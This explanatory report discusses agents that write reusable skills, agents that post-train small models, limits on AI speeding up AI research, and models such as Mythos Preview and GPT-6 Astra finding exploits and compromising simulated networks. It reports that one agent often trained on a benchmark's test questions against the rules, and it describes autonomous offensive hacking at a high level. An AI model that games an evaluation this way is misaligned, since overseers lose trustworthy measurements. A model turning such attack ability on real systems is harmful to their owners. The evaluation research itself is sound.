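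The companies made these judgements about their own models, based partly on outside tests. SecureBio, the organisation behind ABC-Bench, says that major AI firms have used the benchmark, and the benchmark's tasks appear in Anthropic and OpenAI's 2025 reports on their models. An outside test makes the score more credible, but the company still decides what score should trigger stronger protections.

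The novice trial was a partial check on these judgements after the fact, since participants could use models including Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series. The trial was not fully independent of the industry, because the Frontier Model Forum was one of its two funders and had a representative on the board that advised on the design and authorised publication. However, neither funder had authority over how the researchers ran the trial. The results are consistent with the companies' caution. They make it unlikely that using those models through a chat window more than doubled or tripled novices' chance of success at a typical laboratory task, but a smaller effect is possible. They are also weak evidence about trained biologists, who could recognise a wrong answer and already have the practical skills that the novices lacked.

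## Agents that write their own tools and train other models

When an agent gets better at a task, it can preserve the improvement by saving code and instructions for later runs or by training a model. The improvement can then carry over to other tasks, and other people can use the code, instructions or model.

### Writing, testing and storing code

Suppose the agent that wrote the librarian's program for overdue books keeps it for next month. The cycle goes like this:

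1. The agent writes a program and revises it until its checks pass.
2. It saves the program with some instructions and a short description of when to use it.
3. At the start of a later run, the scaffold puts the descriptions of the stored skills into the prompt, but not their contents.
4. If a description fits the new task, the agent loads that skill and runs the saved code.

Voyager, a well-known early agent from 2023, played the video game Minecraft by writing short programs for actions, keeping the ones that worked and building longer programs out of them. In LATM (*Large Language Models as Tool Makers*), from the same year, a strong model wrote and checked a function for one type of problem, and a cheaper model then used it on new problems of that type.

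Saved code helps most on long tasks. An agent that is 95% reliable at each step completes a 32-step task 19% of the time. If a saved function does 20 of those steps correctly every time, only 12 uncertain steps remain and the success rate rises to 54%. But if the function contains a mistake, every run that uses the function repeats it.

Many of today's agents use a format for skills that Anthropic introduced in October 2025. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions and, optionally, programs and reference material. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million public skills, some of them probably duplicates, compared with 37,000 in its January 2026 count. Most skills are short, and about 60% contain only the instruction file.

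### What skills written by people add

To measure how much skills help, Li and colleagues assembled 87 tasks, such as estimating flood risk, comparing investment funds' filings and scheduling a factory, from eight fields. Most would take a specialist one to four hours, and about a third would take longer. A program marked each result pass or fail. The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and scaffold on every task, three times without skills and three times with human-written skills. The skills could explain how to solve a class of problems but could not contain the answer to the task.

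Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. GLM 5.1, an open model, passed 32.7% of the time without skills and 58.4% with them. No model reached 58.4% without skills.

In the flood task, agents had to use river flow records to find places at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they often made up their own statistical method and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that specified the US Geological Survey's method and the functions to carry it out, they passed 68.5% of the time. The agents could already write the code but didn't know the standard procedure, and a gap like this can hold back an otherwise capable model.

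The gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics, at 9.7. Li and colleagues think skills help most where the training data contains little about how specialists work. On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills lowered the pass rate, by at most 7.4 points. Some of these skills prescribed a heavier method than the task needed, and others led the agent away from a simpler approach that would have worked. The longest skills barely helped, but only five tasks had skills that long.

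These averages probably overstate how much skills help in ordinary use. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the skills came from the top quarter by quality. The agents also had access only to the relevant skills. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, point out that a deployed agent has to pick the right skill from the library its user has installed, and that loading the wrong one can be worse than loading none. They have designed an experiment to measure the difference but have not yet published results.

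### Skills that models write for themselves

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills. In one session, an agent studied the task and wrote a skill without solving it. In a second session, a fresh agent with only that skill attempted the task.

| Pass rate | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
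| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three did worse with their own skills than with none. Li and colleagues examined a small number of runs to find out why. In 10 of the 12 with GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the second agent never opened the skill. In one run with Claude, writing the skill took up the whole session, leaving nothing for the task. One agent wrote confidently in its skill that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and the agents that used that skill reported a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

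Unopened skills don't fully explain the results. A skill that an agent never opens shouldn't lower its score, yet GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored more than 11 points lower with skills available than without them. The scoring was also imperfect. Ten days after the runs, the maintainers changed the 3D scan test to also accept the answer in millimetres.

In *CoEvoSkills*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) got a very different result on 85 of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 30.6% of the time without skills, 53.5% with human-written skills and 71.1% with skills it had written itself.

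The two studies largely agree about first drafts. When Zhang and colleagues had the model write skills in a single pass, the pass rate was 32.0%, barely better than with no skills. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolve Where It Matters*, tried first drafts with three newer models on the full benchmark, and the results ranged from 5.8 points worse than no skills to 2.3 points better. The large gain in CoEvoSkills came from what happened after the first draft:

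1. One session of the model writes a skill and uses it to attempt the task.
2. A separate session, which can't see the skill or the reasoning behind it, writes tests based on the instructions, the input files and the output.
3. If the output fails these tests, the second session explains what went wrong and the first revises the skill.
4. Once the output passes, the benchmark's own hidden tests check a fresh run, and the first session receives only a pass or a fail.
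5. After a fail, the second session writes stricter tests and the cycle repeats, for up to five rounds of hidden tests.

Zhang and colleagues then gave six other models the skills that Opus 4.6 had written. The models' pass rates rose by 35.4 to 44.1 percentage points. Mistral Large 3 went from 4.9% to 43.1%, well above Opus 4.6 without skills. Much weaker models can therefore benefit from skill files that a strong model only has to write once.

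However, the researchers scored the skills on the same tasks that the model had used to write them. They showed that skills transfer between models, but didn't test whether they transfer to new tasks. One finished skill, for finding a planet's orbital period from the changing brightness of its star, contained nine working functions tuned to the required precision. It may be a general method or something closer to a saved solution, and the only way to find out is to test it on new problems of the same kind. SkillsBench had a stricter rule for its human-written skills, which had to be written independently of the tasks.

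The agents in CoEvoSkills also started with background documents that the agents without skills didn't have. In a single run, the documents alone raised the pass rate from 30.6% to 42.4%, so they may account for more than a quarter of the 40.5-point gain.

The method was less effective when Tan and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.5. The model solved 52 of the 87 tasks with the method and 39 without skills, a gain of 14.9 percentage points. GPT-5.5 had less room to improve, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because the method fixed only 27% of the failures in this experiment, compared with 58% in the original one. GPT-5.5 solved 59 tasks with Tan and colleagues' own method, which checks whether the agent followed each instruction in a skill before deciding what to revise.

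Even these gains may overstate how much the skills help. Tan and colleagues count a task as solved if the agent passes once in up to six attempts, while the agent without skills gets one attempt. An agent with a 30% chance of passing on each attempt would pass at least once in six attempts 88% of the time, even if it learned nothing from revision. CoEvoSkills avoids this problem by rerunning the finished skills several times.

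### Why the verifier matters

A verifier is whatever decides that a piece of work is good enough to keep, such as a set of tests. Suppose 30% of an agent's drafts are right, and its tests accept every right draft but also a share $f$ of the wrong ones. If the agent keeps writing new drafts until the tests accept one, the chance that the stored draft is right is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7f}.$$

If the tests accept half of the wrong drafts, fewer than half of the stored skills will be right. If they accept only 5% of them, about 90% of the stored skills will be right, even though the model is no better at writing skills.

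In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the pass rate dropped from 71.1% to 41.1% when they removed the second session, which explained what had gone wrong, and left only the hidden tests' pass-or-fail results. That was about the same rate as with the background documents alone. These figures come from single runs.

The hidden tests mattered as well. In the planet task, the model's own tests accepted any period within 1% of the estimate they used, while the hidden tests required five correct decimal places. The skill passed all 15 of the model's tests but failed the hidden ones. Later, the model's tests rejected an answer that was more accurate than the estimate they used. Zhang and colleagues write that without the hidden tests' results, the agent would have kept adjusting a method that couldn't reach the required precision.

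Hidden tests seldom exist outside benchmarks. An agent can still build a useful library of programs, because it can test them by running them, but in work with slower feedback it may save something wrong while confident that it is right.

### Training another model in ten hours

An agent can also make a gain last by training a model. Developers first train a base model, which only continues text, and then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do post-training by themselves.

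Each agent received a small base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful graphics processor. It received no training data or starter code, so it had to find or make the data, choose a method, write the programs and hand in a trained model. The researchers paired each of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with each of seven tests, for 28 combinations. The rules forbade training on the test questions or handing in a different model. Another language model checked for violations, and any run it flagged received the base model's score.

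In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a base model's programming. The agent first tried training the model on about 203,000 examples, but the job timed out after nearly six hours. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again, fixed a missing file that had stopped the model from loading, and used the remaining time for another round of training. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%. Running Opus 4.5 cost $4.62, and Rank and colleagues put the cost of the processor at up to about $30 a run.

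The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5%, and the versions that their developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. The weights favour tests on which professional post-training had added least:

$$w_i\propto\frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}}-s_i^{\text{base}}},$$

where $s_i$ is the score on test $i$.

Much of the agents' improvement may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Showing the base models a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised their average to 18.1%. Rank and colleagues expected that agents could reach about 30% fairly easily by fixing formats and teaching models to follow instructions, and that going further would be harder.

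Agents had passed that level by November 2026. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists a score of 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 39.0% for its own system, which runs on the open model GLM-5.2. The table compares Opus 4.6 in March with TrainExplorer in November.

| Test | Base models | March 2026 | November 2026 | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5% | 75.9% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
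| School mathematics | 20.4% | 41.0% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Programming | 12.8% | 24.7% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 25.5% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 18.8% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.0% | 11.4% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 23.2% | 39.0% | 51.1% |

The best result in these papers closed 36% of the gap in scores between the base models and the official ones at first, and 72% eight months later.

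Part of GLM-5.2's performance came from the scaffold. It scored 31.7% in Claude Code, a general coding scaffold, and 7.3 points higher in TrainExplorer. TrainExplorer gives the model a library of more than 300 papers on training methods and has it change one part of the training process at a time, which isolates the effect of each change. In Claude Code, the agent mostly refined its first idea and switched strategies only 9.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% in TrainExplorer.

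### What narrow success means

Agents have overtaken professionals at training models for function calling, a test of whether a model can write a correct tool call with the exact arguments. In March, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B base model to 89% on this test, while Google's post-trained version scored 67%.

That result should be treated with some caution, because the same agent often trained on this test's questions, which broke the rules. The 89% run must have passed the check for cheating, or it would have received the base model's score, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the check can miss cases. Later results support the finding. In *TrainExplorer*'s comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94.4% on function calling across all four base models, well above the official 85.0%. Other agents did much worse, with Kimi K3 averaging 9.7% and Grok 4.5 averaging 1.5%, the same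 as the base models without further training.

The comparison with the official models is also uneven. Their developers trained them to chat, reason, write code and refuse harmful requests in many languages. The agents trained models to score high on one test, and a model trained for function calling may have become worse at everything else. For this reason, Rank and colleagues don't claim that agents can replace the teams that build general assistants.

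For someone who wants one particular ability, though, a model that is bad at everything else may be good enough. The weighted average of 23.2% or 39.0% is then the wrong figure, because an agent that is far from automating post-training as a whole can still add a single skill to a small model in a day, for tens of dollars. On function calling, training also improved the models beyond what a better prompt would have shown, since the base models scored only 1.7% with worked examples in the prompt.

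This works best when the ability has a clear format, suitable data is available, and a program can score the answers. Function calling meets all three conditions. Graduate-level science depends much more on knowledge, and even the best agents in these comparisons ended only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which largely resisted further training on biology, fit the same pattern. Ten hours on one processor seems to be enough to teach a small model how to respond, but not to teach it a science. Dangerous abilities that depend on rare knowledge would therefore be harder to add this way than abilities that consist mostly of applying known methods and checking the result.

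### Teaching a model to train models

In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to be better at training other models. They built 281 training tasks, mostly by having agents turn published research papers into working tests. Frontier models attempted these tasks, and the researchers kept 324 sessions that followed good practice and produced a measurable improvement. They then fine-tuned an open 35-billion-parameter model on these sessions.

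Its score on PostTrainBench rose from 13.1% to 30.0%. Before the fine-tuning, the model completed at least one training run in only 15 of the 28 combinations, often because its programs failed. Afterwards, it completed at least one in all 28. It outscored GLM-5.2 by less than half a point, although Gao and colleagues say the models it learnt from were weaker than GLM-5.2. Because the margin was so small, this is only weak evidence that a model can outperform the models it learns from by training only on their successes.

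The choice of training sessions made a large difference. On a shorter version of the benchmark with its own scoring, the model scored 53.3 when it learnt from sessions that both followed good practice and improved the result. It scored 30.7 when the researchers selected sessions only for good practice, and 26.1 when they selected them only for improving the result.

Keeping only successful sessions also limited what the model could learn. Frontier models rarely improved results on the hardest mathematics tasks, so the researchers had few sessions from those tasks to keep, and the fine-tuned model remained weak at training other models for competition mathematics.

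### Whether the process feeds on itself

Agents that can train models might train better agents, which would then train still better models. Gao and colleagues did not test this. They used their model to train smaller models, not its own successor.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" still means work under human supervision, though, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

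The two findings are compatible. If AI does a fraction $f$ of the work and does it $s$ times as fast as people would, while the rest takes as long as before, then the whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

With $f=0.26$, the total speed-up is at most 1.35, even if AI does its share instantly. Doubling the pace would require AI to do at least half of the work. These figures are rough because a share of the work may not equal the same share of the time. People may also use the hours they save for research they would not otherwise have done.

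Some of the remaining work is also hard to speed up or hand over, because large experiments need computing power and choosing what to study takes judgement.

For progress to keep accelerating, each gain has to produce another that is at least as large. Suppose every improvement in AI's research ability leads to a further improvement $r$ times its size. If $r$ is 0.5, a first gain of 10% leads to further gains of 5%, 2.5% and so on, and the total levels off at about 20%. If $r$ is above 1, each gain is larger than the last. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, which in this simplified picture means that $r$ was below 1. Because $r$ could rise as agents take on more of the work, this estimate is weak evidence about the following year.

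A single dangerous ability could still appear quickly without any such acceleration. To train a small model for one purpose, or to write a skill and pass it to weaker models, an agent needs only a good verifier and enough examples or attempts. Both are easiest to get in software.

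## From general coding skill to attacks on software

Hacking is mostly work on software, so an agent can get quick feedback that laboratory biology doesn't provide. It can attack a test copy of a program thousands of times and see at once whether each attempt worked. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code or data that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers don't yet know about. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, although the company had not explicitly trained it to. If this account is right, the model is the best example so far of a general skill leading to a dangerous one.

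### Why repairing and attacking overlap

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute these abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. They write that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Fixing a bug and exploiting it take mostly the same work. The librarian's program for overdue books, for example, crashed because it misread the dates. To repair it, a programmer has to read the code, guess the cause, and test the guess by entering a date that triggers the crash. The programmer can then correct the code or crash the program again at will.

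A serious attack requires more than crashing a program. Operating systems and browsers have layers of protection, and an attacker may need to combine several vulnerabilities to get past them. One of Mythos Preview's browser exploits used four. Writing an exploit is therefore a long task, and a model can improve a great deal at it by making fewer mistakes per step and recovering from more of them.

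Many kinds of flaw are also easy to verify. Standard software can detect when a program misuses memory, and Carlini and colleagues say that it separates real memory flaws from imagined ones perfectly. They used it with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all 112 flaws they reported to the developers of Firefox turned out to be real. In the earlier formula for verifiers, $f$ is therefore near zero, so an agent can discard its wrong guesses without human help.

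In their search for zero-days, the researchers used the same simple scaffold for Mythos Preview as in their earlier searches, with a prompt of about a paragraph. A better scaffold therefore doesn't explain the model's results.

### From crashes to control

Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects, which have roughly 7,000 entry points (places where a program takes in data). The model gets one run at each entry point, and the researchers grade the worst crash it causes on five tiers, from a basic crash at tier 1 to complete control over what the program does next at tier 5. For someone opening a document, a tier 1 crash might mean restarting the program, while a tier 5 crash could let a stranger run commands on the computer.

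| Worst crash | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 (at tier 3) | a handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many of the milder crashes as the earlier models, but it also reached the top tier on ten fully up-to-date targets, while the earlier models reached it on none. Ten successes in 7,000 runs is a rate of only 0.14%. The earlier models might also be able to reach the top tier, but their lack of successes makes a rate much above one in 2,300 unlikely.

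The contrast was larger when the models started from known flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a set of Firefox vulnerabilities, and it produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which was about two months newer, it produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way on 29 more.

They also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious kind of vulnerability overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. The report doesn't give the number of engineers who tried or their failure rate, so this is an anecdote. A controlled trial like the one with novices in biology would be much better evidence of how much the model helps an untrained person.

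### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic's claim about training is hard to verify because the company keeps its training data and tasks confidential. Because of the word "explicitly", the claim could also be true even if the model learned to attack software from training meant for other purposes. A model trained to repair real programs has probably repaired some security flaws, and text from the web includes decades of published security research.

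One way to test the claim would be to retrain the model without any security material, much as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology with their small models. Only Anthropic could do this for Mythos Preview, and it would be very expensive. Without such an experiment, we can't tell how much of the ability came from general skill and how much from security work that happened to be in its training.

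Outsiders could not check most of the model's discoveries in April either. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities had no patch yet, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes (short strings computed from a text) of some of its reports and promised to release the reports later. Anyone can then recompute the hash of a released report and confirm that Anthropic had the same document in April. Anthropic also hired security experts to judge how serious flaws were, which a matching hash cannot show. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of 198 cases and were within one level in 98%.

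The security blog flyingpenguin complained in *The Boy That Cried Mythos* that the model's 244-page system card gives no count of zero-days, breakdown by severity or false-alarm rate, and that the figure of "thousands" appears only in the launch posts. This is a fair criticism of the documentation. Outside organisations have since tested the model's abilities, so the evidence for them no longer comes only from Anthropic. However, those tests can't establish how the model acquired the abilities.

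### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding vulnerabilities from developing exploits. An attack needs both, but progress can be faster in one than in the other.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into an index built on the same principle as its general index. Mythos Preview's score in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

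Some people had seen little difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that many of them had compared GPT-5.5 with an early Mythos checkpoint that was about equally good. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so they could not have shown a large difference.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two newer benchmarks that left models more room for improvement. ExploitBench contains 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview ran code of its own choosing in 21 cases. No other model did so with the standard scaffold, though one did in 2 cases with a proprietary scaffold. ExploitGym has 898 vulnerabilities from a wider range of programs. With security protections switched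 off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview's lead was smaller on SCONE-bench, Anthropic's own test, in which models try to take money from simulated financial contracts. It took $35 million in simulated funds, and the next best model took about $20 million. Anthropic also ran its own models on the two newer benchmarks, so some of the data in Epoch AI's independent analysis came from Anthropic, though ExploitBench's developers verified the results and records Anthropic sent them.

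Epoch AI knew of no suitable, unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded publicly. The counts exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, just as Anthropic's partners began using the model.

Spending could explain much of this rise. Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and a company that runs many more searches will find more flaws even with an older model. The number of attempts also mattered in Carlini and colleagues' work. Their most serious find in the operating system OpenBSD was a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000, and they could not have known beforehand which would succeed.

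Epoch AI also describes cases in which other models did nearly as well. The security company AISLE claims that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence if the small models saw only short extracts of code, because recognising a flaw in an extract is far easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found issues better than earlier tools had. But experts had already audited curl heavily and checked it with several AI scanners, so there may have been little left to find.

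Other users were more impressed. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, compared Mythos Preview to elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Both advantages come partly from its skill at exploitation, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

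This helps explain why the change looked so sudden. Earlier models could already do the first half of an attack, finding flaws, but almost always failed at the second. Once a model could do both, it could carry out a whole attack. A developer who measured only how well models found flaws would have seen a modest improvement and missed the more dangerous one.

### Whole attacks on simulated networks

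An attacker who wants a company's data usually has to move through several computers and solve a different problem on each. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether language models can do this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

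AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. UC Today noted that it was about as accurate as several other leading models on isolated apprentice-level exercises. These results are compatible because a small advantage on each step can compound into a large one over 32 steps.

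*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes AISI's May test of a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in 3. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range that imitates a network controlling industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck on that range. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, accuracy per step would only need to rise from 96.3% to 98.4% to go from 3 completions to 6.

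With ten attempts each, a rise from 3 to 6 could easily be due to chance. The success on Cooling Tower and Epoch AI's finding that the later version was stronger make a real improvement more likely. If the improvement was real, a test of one checkpoint may understate what the next can do, even when both have the same name.

AISI also calculates time horizons for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate, using shorter, self-contained exercises. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months. Over a year, the horizon would become about 2.8 times as long at the first rate and about 5.9 times as long at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend.

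AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend. It had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under a token limit that AISI considers low. The test could therefore no longer show where the model would begin to fail. METR's software tasks had a similar problem.

The ranges were also easier than many real networks. No defenders watched them, they lacked common defensive software, and the tests did not penalize a model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The model began with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside.

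### OpenAI's threshold decisions

OpenAI sorts its models by cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, where "Critical" is the level above "High". A model is Critical if it can find zero-days and write working exploits for them in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

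In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests showed large advances in coding by agents and in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not say that either advance had caused the other, so its account only loosely supports Anthropic's explanation.

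OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), about seven months after its first High model. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which had been far too hard for almost every model in May. Because Astra might have seen the benchmark's vulnerabilities during training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the test. In expert-led assessments, Astra also used previously unknown flaws to break through a browser's protections and take full control of an operating system.

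*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside company Irregular, gives a more qualified account. The tests, carried out with OpenAI, used current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest group, called Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

This is hard to reconcile with a threshold that refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI and Irregular may have tested different targets or meant different things by "hardened". A model might also succeed against one browser and one operating system but fail against most others. The evidence OpenAI published shows that Astra could do what the threshold describes in some cases, and whether those amount to "many" is a matter of judgement. Given the consequences of being wrong, it was reasonable to apply the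 stronger protections without waiting for more evidence.

### A hardened network

AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It imitates a firm that does sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for research and administration, encrypted traffic and automatic protection on each computer. Earlier ranges had a planted route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that nobody planted one in this range, so the testers did not know in advance whether an attack was possible.

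GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model that OpenAI also rates as Critical, reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra reached it in all 11 runs that finished, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never reached it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

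The models received the goal and no hints. They formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own software when the software they had was not enough. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. The behavior is an example of agents developing an ability during a task.

The same two generations of model look quite different from one test to another:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
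|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, finished runs | none solved | 11 of 11 solved |
| Irregular's challenges on real systems | 15% | 38% |
| Irregular's long scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Irregular's short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Irregular's short tasks: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular's short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

On Irregular's larger sets, the older model already had some success, and the newer one had roughly twice as much or more. On Zero Energy alone, the ability seems to appear from nothing, but Zero Energy is a single network with a single goal, so a model that can find a way through it will probably do so on most runs. Results on evasion (avoiding detection) hardly changed, so a large gain in one part of hacking doesn't guarantee a gain in the others.

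AISI mistakenly configured the network so that the models could reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the models still had no login details. The range also had no security staff to respond to attacks, and AISI had to turn off an important Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. If GPT-5.6 Sol began from the same position, the configuration mistake does not explain why it failed.

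The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for performance on the range, since a better scaffold or a larger budget might have helped the models. But they might do worse against a real company, whose staff might notice the attack within the first of those 15 hours.

### From the range to real attacks

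The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, published Peter Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) alongside the results. Haigh cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He considered it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

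Real attacks that use AI have become more common. The NCSC received more reports of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, though part of the increase could come from victims becoming more alert to the signs. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC found these attacks used known weaknesses and gave attackers nothing that an ordinary criminal lacked, but were faster, cheaper and more persistent. So far, the reported harm has come mainly from automating ordinary attacks, which has not required the skills that set Mythos Preview and Astra apart.

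This may be partly because developers restrict those skills. AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, but the public versions have them turned on. Such restrictions give less protection once similar models are free to download. AISI found that recent open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

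### How far a general skill became a dangerous one

Mythos Preview and Astra are good evidence that a dangerous ability can grow very quickly from one model to the next. They are weaker evidence that tools can turn one ability into another without retraining, because in both cases the developer had trained a new model, and the older models had tools too. On ExploitBench, the proprietary scaffold raised one model from no successes to 2, while Mythos Preview had 21 with the standard scaffold. All of these attacks required tools, since a model can't test an exploit without running it, but most of the improvement came from the better model.

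Writing exploits is also about as close to ordinary programming as a dangerous ability can be, because it uses the same knowledge and much of the same procedure, and a computer can check the result. Neither case shows that better coding would improve a model as much in a field where it has to learn new facts or wait days for feedback. Even within hacking, evasion did not improve along with the other skills.

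There was also some warning. Cyber horizons had been growing for more than a year, earlier models were already finding real flaws, and Opus 4.6 had written a working Firefox exploit twice. Someone could have guessed from those two successes that a better model would succeed more often, though probably not 181 times. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend, which means the trend would have reached the same level within a year.

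Whether Anthropic meant to train the model in hacking matters for predicting who will have such a model next. If the ability comes from general coding skill, every developer competing to build better coding models will eventually produce one that is good at hacking, even if the developer never tests for it. If the ability depends on security training, a developer could leave that training out. The close overlap between repairing software and attacking it makes the first explanation more plausible. The rapid progress of open models also fits that explanation, although their developers may have trained them on security tasks.

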